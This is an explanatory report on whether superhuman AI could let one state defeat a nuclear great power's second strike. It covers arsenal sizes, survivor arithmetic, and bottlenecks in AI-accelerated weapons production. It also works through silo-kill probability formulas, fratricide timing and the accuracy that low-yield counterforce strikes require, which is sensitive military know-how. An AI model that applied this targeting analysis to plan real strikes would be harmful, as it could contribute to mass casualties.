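# Whether superhuman AI could give one state military dominance over a nuclear-armed great power

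## What dominance over a nuclear-armed state would require

Nuclear deterrence keeps a rival from attacking by making the punishment it expects worse than anything it could win. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and among the three with the largest arsenals (the United States, Russia and China) this threat limits what one state can force on another. Some AI researchers and strategists argue that a state with a large enough lead in AI could remove that limit, perhaps by finding and destroying a rival's weapons or making them useless, and then dictate terms. The boldest versions of the argument assume superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sceptics answer that the rival can still deter an attack even if only a few of its warheads would get through. Much of the disagreement depends on concepts that nuclear strategists developed during the Cold War,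 and on how many weapons each state has and where it keeps them.

### Deterrence and the second strike

A threat to punish a nuclear attack is credible only if the threatening state could absorb the attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. Strategists call this second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote an essay on AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. On the podcast, Lalwani says attacking first would be suicidal as long as both states have this capability. This situation is known as mutual vulnerability, or mutual assured destruction. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it could still be fired after the worst attack the other side could mount.

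Winter-Levy argues that a contest between nuclear states depends less on which one is stronger than on which one will run the greater risk of nuclear war over the matter at hand. By his figure the American economy is about 15 times Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over anything the Russians care about deeply. Nuclear weapons deter only when the stakes are fairly high, however. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American warheads did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian counterstrike.

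A counterforce attack targets the opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities. It can have two aims. A disarming first strike, which some strategists call a "splendid" first strike, is meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate meaningfully. Damage limitation is meant only to make the retaliation smaller. If a state has 300 warheads that can reach its enemy and the enemy destroys 270 of them on the ground, the attack has greatly limited the damage but has not disarmed the state, which could still destroy perhaps 30 cities. Evidence that AI would improve counterforce is therefore evidence that it would help limit damage, but much stronger evidence is needed to show that it would give a state dominance.

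The victim can also retaliate without relying on its missiles to survive a first strike. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors detect an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands.

### How the three large arsenals are based

Governments protect their missiles by putting them in hardened underground silos, on mobile launchers (large trucks that carry and fire them) or in submarines at sea. They can also put weapons on bombers, which are safe only when they are in the air or scattered before an attack arrives.

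*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that the world had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, 83 per cent of them held by the United States and Russia. The figures below come from that chapter, except for the split of Russian missiles between silos and trucks, which comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

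| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
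| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

The United States relies heavily on its submarines. Twelve of the 14 are normally assigned missiles, and eight to 10 are on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. The submarines carry about 970 deployed warheads, compared with 400 on silo-based missiles, which carry one each. The United States has no mobile land-based launchers because, Winter-Levy says, the public would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on the highways.

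*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. Two of its 13 missile submarines are usually in overhaul, which leaves 11 armed with about 704 warheads in total. A few silos are probably empty too, because one missile regiment appears to have given up its old missiles and is waiting for new ones. The bombers are the most vulnerable part of the force. They normally carry no nuclear weapons, and on 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed seven of them on the ground with drones.

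China is harder to read. It stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from the missiles, so a surprise attack in peacetime might face only a few dozen weapons that were ready to fire. On paper that makes it the easiest of the three to disarm. But the posture is changing. China has built about 320 silos for one type of solid-fuelled missile; Kristensen and Korda assign those silos some 150 warheads, and the US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. An attacker who could not tell a full silo from an empty one would have to aim at all of them. China's submarines now keep up near-continuous patrols, possibly with warheads aboard. The Department of Defense also believes that Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, which is what launch on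 warning needs. (China has a further 300 mobile launchers for a shorter-range missile, about a third of them with a nuclear role. That missile threatens American bases and allies in Asia more than it threatens American cities.)

Of the roughly 4,000 warheads deployed worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. For mobile launchers, the comparable figure is the number out of garrison on an ordinary day, because a launcher parked in its garage is as stationary as a silo and much easier to destroy. Russia and China have strong reasons to conceal that number. Outside estimates of nuclear forces are also becoming less reliable, because Russia stopped supplying data under New START, its treaty with the United States, after September 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

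### Two kinds of dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts the military advantages that AI might bring into two tiers. With subnuclear dominance, a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself and give its holder a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Examples include sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and so expose submarines, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops whatever the rival fires back.

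Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AI race but kept a working nuclear deterrent, it could still defend its own territory. It would lose the power to police the globe, however, and could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If it also lost the deterrent, they argue, the winner could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world.

The tiers are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because the victim can decide to respond with nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, allows nuclear use in response to attacks on critical state or military infrastructure if the damage would disrupt a response by its nuclear forces. It also allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure "comprehensively",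 as in the example of Hendrycks and colleagues, could easily meet the infrastructure condition, even if its owner sought only subnuclear dominance. Kristensen and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans to match the doctrine. Still, a state that wanted subnuclear dominance would have to keep its victories small enough, or far enough from anything nuclear, that the loser did not use its nuclear weapons.

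### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three broad ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate:

- A state could destroy the whole arsenal in a disarming first strike, which means locating every weapon, submarines and mobile launchers included.
- It could disable the rival's NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the sensors, command posts and links by which leaders detect an attack and order a launch. The weapons would survive but never receive the order.
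- It could build missile defences strong enough that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

An attack on Russia's NC3 would probably have to do more than stop the few people who can authorise a launch. Analysts believe that only three men hold the briefcases used to do so, and that President Putin's order needs the signature of one of the other two. But Russia also keeps three missiles without warheads at Yurya, which appear to serve as backup transmitters for sending launch codes when other links have failed.

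### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a state has $N$ launchers, and an attacker destroys each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is $N(1-p)$, and the chance that none survives is $p^N$, which shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. With 300 launchers and $p = 0.99$, the attacker should expect three survivors and has about a 5% chance of leaving none. With $p = 0.999$, that chance rises to only about 74%. To be 99% sure of destroying all 300, the attacker would need to reduce the chance of missing each launcher to about 1 in 30,000.

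The same sums for the actual numbers of mobile launchers that carry intercontinental missiles:

| Launchers | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 (China) | 13 survivors; chance of none below 0.001% | 1.3 survivors; 27% | 0.13 survivors; 88% |
| 198 (Russia) | 20 survivors; chance of none below 0.001% | 2 survivors; 14% | 0.2 survivors; 82% |
| 300 | 30 survivors; chance of none below 0.001% | 3 survivors; 5% | 0.3 survivors; 74% |

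These values of $p$ are harder to reach than they look, because $p$ is the product of several probabilities. To destroy a mobile launcher, the attacker has to find it, hit the spot before it drives away, and have the weapon work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, $p$ is about 0.97. Against 300 launchers, that leaves about nine survivors on average, and the chance of leaving none is about one in 8,500.

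The small number of submarines raises the chance of destroying them all. Against Russia's 11 armed boats, $p = 0.99$ would give about a 90% chance of sinking every one, and even $p = 0.9$ would give 31%. But missing a single boat would leave far more warheads. One of Russia's newer boats carries 64, with four on each of its 16 missiles. A Chinese boat carries 12 missiles, with an estimated one warhead each.

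Combining the three routes helps the attacker a good deal. If a first strike destroys 90% of the launchers and missile defences stop 90% of what the survivors fire, 1% of the original arsenal gets through, assuming one warhead per launcher. A first strike that destroyed 99% of the launchers would achieve the same result without defences. If an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also stops nine in ten surviving launchers from firing, the figure falls to 0.1%. A state with a large AI lead would therefore need several very good technologies to work on the same day, but none would have to be perfect.

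The weakest assumption here is that launchers survive independently of one another. Real failures tend to occur together, because one flaw in the software that tells launchers from decoys could spare dozens of launchers at once. A command network is an extreme case, since one overlooked link might carry launch orders to most of the surviving force. Suppose an attack on 300 launchers has a 95% chance of destroying them all and a 5% chance of leaving 60. The expected number of survivors is still three, so a planner who knew only the average could not tell this case from one with independent failures. But the chance of destroying every launcher is now 95% instead of 5%, with a 5% risk of retaliation from 60 launchers.

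### Who thinks AI could meet this standard

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the few to say outright that superhuman AI could give one state military dominance over a nuclear-armed great power. According to Goldstein and Salib, he thinks superintelligent systems will use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. Hendrycks and colleagues are more guarded, saying that AI "might" or "could" deliver the technologies behind a strategic monopoly. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They note that nuclear weapons are old, simple machines with no network connection for a hacker to use, and that physics limits how much usable information about a submarine's engine noise can pass through seawater. But they allow that AI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders.

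Doubters stress how much would have to go right at once for the attacker. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, predicts that superintelligent AI will speed up the old contest between hiding weapons and finding them. AI could help the hiders as much as the finders, and any decisive lead might be brief and hard to recognise while it lasted. Winter-Levy thinks the escape of even one submarine would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory, though how few surviving warheads are enough to deter is disputed. He and Lalwani acknowledge that their doubts assume the threatened state has time to respond. If AI capabilities jumped too fast for that, Lalwani says, the calculus could really change.

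## How an AI lead would turn into weapons, and what slows it

To turn a better AI model into a force that could disarm Russia or China, a government has to design weapons, test them, manufacture thousands of copies, deploy them and train people to use them. Those who think an AI lead could undo nuclear deterrence expect AI to make this process so much faster or cheaper that the rival cannot keep up. Whether they are right depends largely on how much of the time goes to thinking, which AI can do, and how much to waiting for test flights and factories.

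### Making interceptors cheaper than missiles

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a detailed case without assuming superintelligence. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker must do: suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the "nuclear taboo", the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all. He thinks none of the six is physically impossible. Doing them all at the necessary scale has simply cost too much. (The taboo sits oddly on a list of expenses, but he expects accurate missiles with very small warheads to weaken it.)

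Pimpale's argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each unit of spending by the other. The idea comes from the Cold War debate over missile defence. In his example, a country can build one more nuclear missile for $1 million, and its enemy needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, so the first country wins the race by building more missiles. If the enemy then uses a large AI lead to automate most of the labour that goes into interceptors, and the price drops to $100,000, the advantage reverses. The first country, without such AI, still pays $1 million per missile, ten times what its enemy pays to stop it.

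The example depends on interceptors becoming a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, so the costs would be even only if one interceptor is enough to stop each missile. A missile that releases several warheads and decoys may take many interceptors to stop, unless one hits it before the release. Even costs might be good enough against Russia, because the American economy is so much larger, but they would not be against China.

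Pimpale's evidence on whether automated engineering would cut costs even tenfold comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and most of that pays for engineers and analysis. Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and business development take another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of delivering the product, which covers both office jobs such as quality engineering and welding, assembly, launch operations and purchased parts. Pimpale also cites a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors, which ranks aerospace manufacturing at the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate.

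If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, and nothing else changed, total costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of their old level, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would require AI to remove 68% to 80% of the delivery costs as well. Pimpale thinks much of this is possible, because the price of purchased parts largely covers the suppliers' engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although the camera sensor, housing and processor inside may cost a few thousand. The rest covers research and flight-qualification testing, which the makers must spread over few sales. Defence products require even more paperwork, and their makers must hire from a small pool of people with security clearances.

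If star trackers are expensive because makers sell so few, a government that ordered 100,000 would get them cheaply without any AI, and so would its rival. Other costs would barely fall even with AI. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that AI could cut the price of a ground-based American interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, but would do little to lower the cost of the $21 million silo that houses it. The combined cost of missile and silo would then fall less than fourfold, unless several interceptors shared a launch site.

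### Decades of research in a few years

Other writers expect a much larger jump. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, among other works, for the idea that rapid progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage. The paper also gives its own hypothetical, in which AI makes the science of undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond where planners expected it to be when that boat retired.

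Speed matters because slow progress has protected deterrence before. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine in service. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified. In reality, each improvement arrived slowly enough for the other side to adjust. The essayist expects a government with superintelligent AI to automate military research and pull ahead by years, decades or even centuries.

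The essayist also imagines the United States and China filling their interiors with factories that build more factories, while Russia keeps little except its warheads. Pimpale's forecast assumes no progress in robotics, but if robots did the welding and assembly, the delivery costs that limit the savings he forecasts would fall too. Today's factories, mines and power stations would still have to supply the first of these new factories, at something like today's pace.

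Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used the phrase "wonder weapons" before a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned that AI of human level or beyond might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon. His example was a system so good at finding holes in enemy computer defences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", which he defined as one that completely disables the enemy's ability to strike back by cyber means. Such a strike would not disarm a nuclear state, which would still have its missiles. A sudden lead is far easier to imagine in malicious software than in satellites or interceptors, because software needs no production line.

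### Where the time goes

Pimpale accepts that faster thinking has a limit. Even if AI became infinitely capable, he writes, it would at some point stop speeding up research, because people could not run experiments fast enough to keep it supplied with results. He treats this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction $f$ of a job can go $s$ times faster and the rest cannot change, the whole job speeds up by

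$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

However large $s$ becomes, $S$ never exceeds $1/(1-f)$. Take an invented weapon that needs ten years from first idea to working force:

| Stage | Years today | Research and design ten times faster | Testing and production also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Design | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Production | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
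| Deployment and training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 3.9 |

If AI makes research and design, which take up 40% of a weapons programme, ten times faster, the whole programme runs only about 1.6 times faster. Making them instantaneous would save less than five more months, whereas halving the time for testing and production would save two and a half years. Real programmes overlap their stages, and the split between them varies a great deal, but a state that wants a quick military lead from AI has to focus mostly on speeding up the slow stages.

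AI should help most with research and design. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any problem if people can measure success and supply enough computing power and data. Software and electronics fit that description fairly well, but mechanical design fits it less well for now because models often make errors in physical reasoning. Pimpale attributes these errors to a shortage of training data, since people rarely write down how everyday objects behave, and he expects AI companies to buy the data once the skill becomes valuable. He also expects AI to help large teams by writing documentation and passing knowledge between groups that do not talk to each other.

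People disagree even about whether AI will speed up research. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of fitting the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues contrast this with a warning from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who doubt that AI will bring rapid change. If AI helps researchers make better predictions from a wrong theory, they may keep that theory for longer, and progress could slow.

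Testing is hard to speed up because engineers have to build the hardware and try it. AI could help them choose more informative experiments, and good simulations could replace some trials. But a simulation of a new kill vehicle (the part of an interceptor that collides with a warhead) is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on, and some of those have to come from flight tests. Kill vehicles are small, though, and much cheaper to test than the rockets that carry them, so Pimpale expects them to improve quickly.

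He considers production the largest technical uncertainty for both missile defence and submarine detection. Building hundreds of thousands of interceptors to a consistent quality depends on largely tacit knowledge, which technicians learn by doing and seldom write down. He says that production lines and the rate of rocket launches, rather than design, determine how soon the weapons are in place.

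Once weapons are produced, the military still has to adopt them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues in an interview that AI's effect on the military is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". Mitre told the Senate that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a new technology has mattered more than being first to invent it. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also expects social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors to help determine how far AI disrupts the military balance.

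The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) that better advice from AI would not by itself turn an AI lead into military power. Even if AI had brilliant ideas for drone swarms, he writes, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the military would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the swarms. The people making these decisions want different things and know things they do not share. Fearon therefore suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and that this will depend more on the quality of its government and society than on its AI.

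Slow assimilation would delay some weapons more than others. An army that adopts drone swarms has to change how tens of thousands of soldiers fight, while a constellation of satellites and orbital interceptors needs far fewer operators. A disarming strike would still be hard to organise. Pimpale himself says it would take extraordinary coordination among many actors, with no leaks.

### Information that intelligence cannot replace

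An attacker cannot infer everything it needs to know from its data, however well it reasons. Fearon gives the example of a general who picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in a private room. Even if physics determines how the coin lands, an AI system without measurements of the toss cannot predict the result, at least until the general gives the order. Crews can also make their hiding places hard to predict by choosing them at random.

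Secrets about technology are less safe than the locations of hidden weapons. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could work out protected information from unprotected information. British intelligence, they note, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others described it openly. An AI system might rediscover something like that on its own, because it follows from mathematics that anyone can do. They also ask whether AI could approximate what officials said in a private meeting. Guessing what a cabinet probably decided is easier, though, than guessing which of several hundred forest clearings contains a missile truck on a given night.

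An attacker would also have difficulty combining data from thousands of sensors into one picture of where the weapons are. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this problem, as it would arise in a disarming strike, may be intractable for any computer, including a quantum computer. Such results often concern exact answers in the worst case, so an attacker might do well with a good approximation. But even a good approximation would miss some launchers, and an attacker facing hundreds of them must destroy nearly all.

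Fearon's deepest objection is that a state cannot rehearse a disarming strike against its real opponent. Air traffic control is also enormously complex, but it runs every day, so engineers find its faults and fix them, whereas a disarming strike happens once. Planners would have to rely on simulations full of assumptions. AI might improve those simulations, but nobody could easily tell whether the new forecasts were more accurate or badly misleading. This also weakens the optimistic lesson that Pruet and colleagues draw from deep learning, which covers only problems for which people can measure success. A state can measure how often an interceptor hits a test target, but not how often its whole plan would disarm Russia.

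### How large a lead, and for how long

Pimpale estimates a "breakout time" of two to five years from when one country has a sufficient AI lead. His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI that can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming. The estimate seems to leave little room for delay, because he allows three to five years just to build the missile defences. The Trump administration estimates that its Golden Dome missile shield will take three years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers even that optimistic, and expects a rival to use the time to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

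Pimpale put the American lead in AI over China at about seven months in 2026. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would have the same engineering tools at least 17 months before even the shortest breakout ended, and could be using them to make its own missiles cheaper. A "sufficient" lead must therefore be much wider than today's, or keep growing. Pimpale thinks it could grow. Researchers now take secrets with them when they move between AI companies, and governments might stop that. A country with better AI could also use it to improve its AI faster. He is unsure which country would benefit, since the lead could reverse and a longer race favours China, which has greater industrial capacity.

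Whether AI already speeds up AI research is the easiest part of this to check, and the companies' own figures have risen steeply. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

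AI agents did less well in an outside test. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The most capable models are also hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted as the time a skilled human would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR regards its own values above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are too short.

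None of these figures covers the design or manufacture of missiles and satellites. For science in general, Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's impact and no sound way to project it. They add that if AI does sharply accelerate science, a government would take more risk by planning on the historical rate of progress, even though that seems cautious.

The case for breakout is stronger against Russia than against China. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on openly available models several years behind the best, a gap about as long as he thinks breakout would take. The forum essayist also answers "probably not" for China, because it has its own AI industry, but expects Russia's economy and conventional forces to become obsolete. China could change the outlook for Russia by supplying it with chips and advanced models.

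## Nuclear strikes on missile silos and the problem of warning time

Missiles in silos are the easiest nuclear weapons to find, because silos never move and satellites photograph them during construction. But a silo can survive a nuclear explosion that misses it by a few hundred metres, and the defender may launch the missile before the attacking warhead arrives.

### What a silo withstands

A silo is a vertical shaft of reinforced concrete with a heavy door, built to hold a missile ready to fire. The shock wave of a nuclear explosion is generally the greatest threat to a silo, so engineers rate a silo's hardness by the pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi destroys most houses. In the early 1980s, American silos were estimated to withstand up to 2,000 psi.

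Most of China's silos are new. In 2021 independent analysts studying commercial satellite images found three large fields under construction near Yumen, Hami and Ordos, in the north and west, with the silos about three kilometres apart. Kristensen and Korda assign some 150 warheads to these 320 or so silos. If each loaded missile carries one warhead, more than half the silos are empty. China may not have finished loading them, or it may want an attacker to waste warheads on empty silos. The United States once planned a similar system, in which 200 missiles would move among 4,600 shelters.

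Aiming two warheads at each of China's 343 silos would take 686 warheads, about half of the roughly 1,370 that the United States keeps on its land-based and submarine missiles. An attacker who knew which silos were empty could use about 340 fewer.

### Accuracy, yield and the chance of a kill

Analysts estimate the chance that one warhead destroys a silo from two distances. The lethal radius ($LR$) is how close the warhead must explode to wreck the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The standard formula for a single shot is

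$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(LR/CEP)^2}.$$

It assumes that the errors centre on the target and follow the same bell curve in every direction. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the warhead has a 50% chance, as the definition of CEP requires. With a lethal radius of 200 metres, the chance changes quickly with accuracy:

| CEP | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|
| 400 m | 16% |
| 200 m | 50% |
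| 100 m | 94% |
| 50 m | 99.998% |

These figures leave out missiles that fail in flight and warheads that do not explode.

Better accuracy helps an attacker much more than a higher yield, because the lethal radius grows only with about the cube root of the yield. Doubling the yield multiplies the exponent in the formula by about 1.6, while halving the CEP multiplies it by four. The attacker would need a warhead eight times as powerful to get the same benefit from yield.

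### The case that silos are no longer safe

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College used the standard formulas to compare American missiles of 1985 with those of 2017. Assuming a typical silo is hardened to 3,000 psi, they found that a warhead from the best land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying one in 1985 and more than a 74% chance in 2017. The missile and warhead were the same, but better guidance had reportedly cut the CEP from 183 to 120 metres.

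Improved accuracy explains the whole gain. If one missile in five fails, as analysts traditionally assume, the 1985 result implies a lethal radius of about 233 metres. Changing only the CEP in the formula then gives 74%.

Submarine missiles improved far more. Their chance of destroying a silo rose from 9% in 1985 to 80% in 2017 with the more powerful of the two warheads they carry. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a later Belfer Center policy brief by the same researchers, gives about 90%. It probably assumes more reliable missiles, since a warhead this accurate hardly ever misses and its chance of success is almost the same as the missile's chance of working. In 1985 submarines could threaten cities but few silos, and by 2017 they could threaten both.

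An attacker can send several warheads to each silo in case some missiles fail, but the warheads can destroy one another, a problem known as fratricide. They have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's blast and radiation. Six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, the debris cools into a cloud of dust that can wreck an incoming warhead, and the dust takes about 20 minutes to settle. A third warhead would therefore usually arrive too late to help if the first had exploded and missed. Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy has largely solved this problem, because a missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust over the target and warheads that arrive now seldom miss. Their argument works best for one silo at a time, since a successful hit also raises dust, which could spread over neighbouring silos in a dense field before the attacker had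 finished striking them.

The benefit of extra warheads is easy to calculate for 200 silos if each warhead succeeds or fails independently:

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Survivors after two warheads each | Survivors after three warheads each | Chance that three each leave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (land-based missile, 1985) | 42 | 19 | below 0.001% |
| 74% (land-based missile, 2017) | 14 | 3.5 | 3% |
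| 80% (submarine missile, 80% reliable) | 8 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 90% (submarine missile, 90% reliable) | 2 | 0.2 | 82% |

Lieber and Press report 42 surviving silos for a hypothetical 1985 attack, and zero when the attacker aims three of the most reliable warheads at each silo. The zero is an average rounded to a whole number. Even in the case most favourable to the attacker, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one silo survives.

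They also write that American crews can reassign a target within minutes if the missile meant for it fails early in flight, so a planner can hold some missiles in reserve instead of aiming extra warheads at every silo. A newer fuse measures how far a warhead has strayed from its planned path and adjusts the height at which it explodes, so more warheads explode close enough to the target to destroy it. With this fuse, using two of the less powerful submarine warheads per target would leave one silo out of 200 intact.

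### Objections to the numbers

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that errors centre on the target. If a fault in the guidance system or a mistake in the map of the Earth's gravity pushed every warhead 200 metres to one side, a weapon with a 50-metre CEP and a 200-metre lethal radius would destroy its target slightly less than half the time instead of almost always. A second warhead would raise the chance only to about 70%. If the shared error were 300 metres, fewer than one warhead in 100 would succeed, and a second would hardly help. Analysts call this shared error "bias", and Leitenberg (2026) lists it among the constraints on counterforce. Tests may not reveal all of it, because the United States fires its land-based test missiles from California towards the Marshall Islands, whereas missiles fired at Russia would fly over the Arctic.

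In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many in Washington feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy American silos. Some American experts replied that the uncertainties of any nuclear attack would keep Moscow from exploiting such an advantage, as *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts. The fear still helped justify a large American build-up, including the accurate MX missile. According to Pimpale, a secret 1983 government study indicated that, under generous assumptions, the MX might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

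The damage depends heavily on whose missiles are attacking. In a more recent simulation, War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Montoya and Kemp modelled Russian strikes on the 400 American silos. They assumed every Russian missile worked perfectly and ignored fratricide, so their results overstate the damage. The smallest attack still left about 205 missiles and the largest about 102. If the smallest attack used one warhead per silo, each warhead had roughly a 49% chance of destroying its target, which is what the formula gives when the CEP is about the same as the lethal radius. Lieber and Press note that the technology behind American accuracy is within reach of other nuclear states. However, a country with a research lead would still have to build the missiles it needs.

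Other critics accept the trend in accuracy but dispute the conclusion. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines are becoming vulnerable. A letter to the editor published by the American Physical Society argues more broadly that improvements in many technologies do not add up to a new era. Jan Ludvik accepts that accuracy has undermined hardening but doubts the evidence on submarines and mobile launchers (Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*). None of these objections shows that a silo would be safe from several accurate warheads, but a state that also has submarines does not need its silos to be safe.

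Lieber and Press describe their results as the output of a model, and they do not calculate how many missiles the victim could launch before the attack arrived.

### How many people would a strike kill?

High-yield attacks on silos cause enormous fallout because the warhead has to explode near the ground, where the fireball sucks up soil and mixes it with radioactive material that later falls over a wide area. An explosion higher up causes much less fallout, but a large warhead detonated that high is too far from the silo to destroy it. Lieber and Press calculate that an attacker who wants to avoid fallout can use at most 0.35 kilotons against a 3,000-psi silo and at most 50 kilotons against a 1,000-psi shelter that protects a mobile launcher.

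Such small weapons have to be extremely accurate. A warhead with a thousandth of the yield has about a tenth of the lethal radius, so the 233-metre radius above would shrink to about 23 metres. Lieber and Press say a 0.3-kiloton bomb would need a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, which gives roughly an 80% to 97% chance of success under the formula.

They estimated casualties with HPAC, an unclassified US Defense Department program that models how fallout spreads. They modeled attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea, using invented locations because the real ones are secret. Both attacks had a better than 95% chance of destroying each target. Ten 455-kiloton warheads, two per site, would have killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, four per site, would have caused deaths comparable to those from conventional operations, provided the sites lay outside cities.

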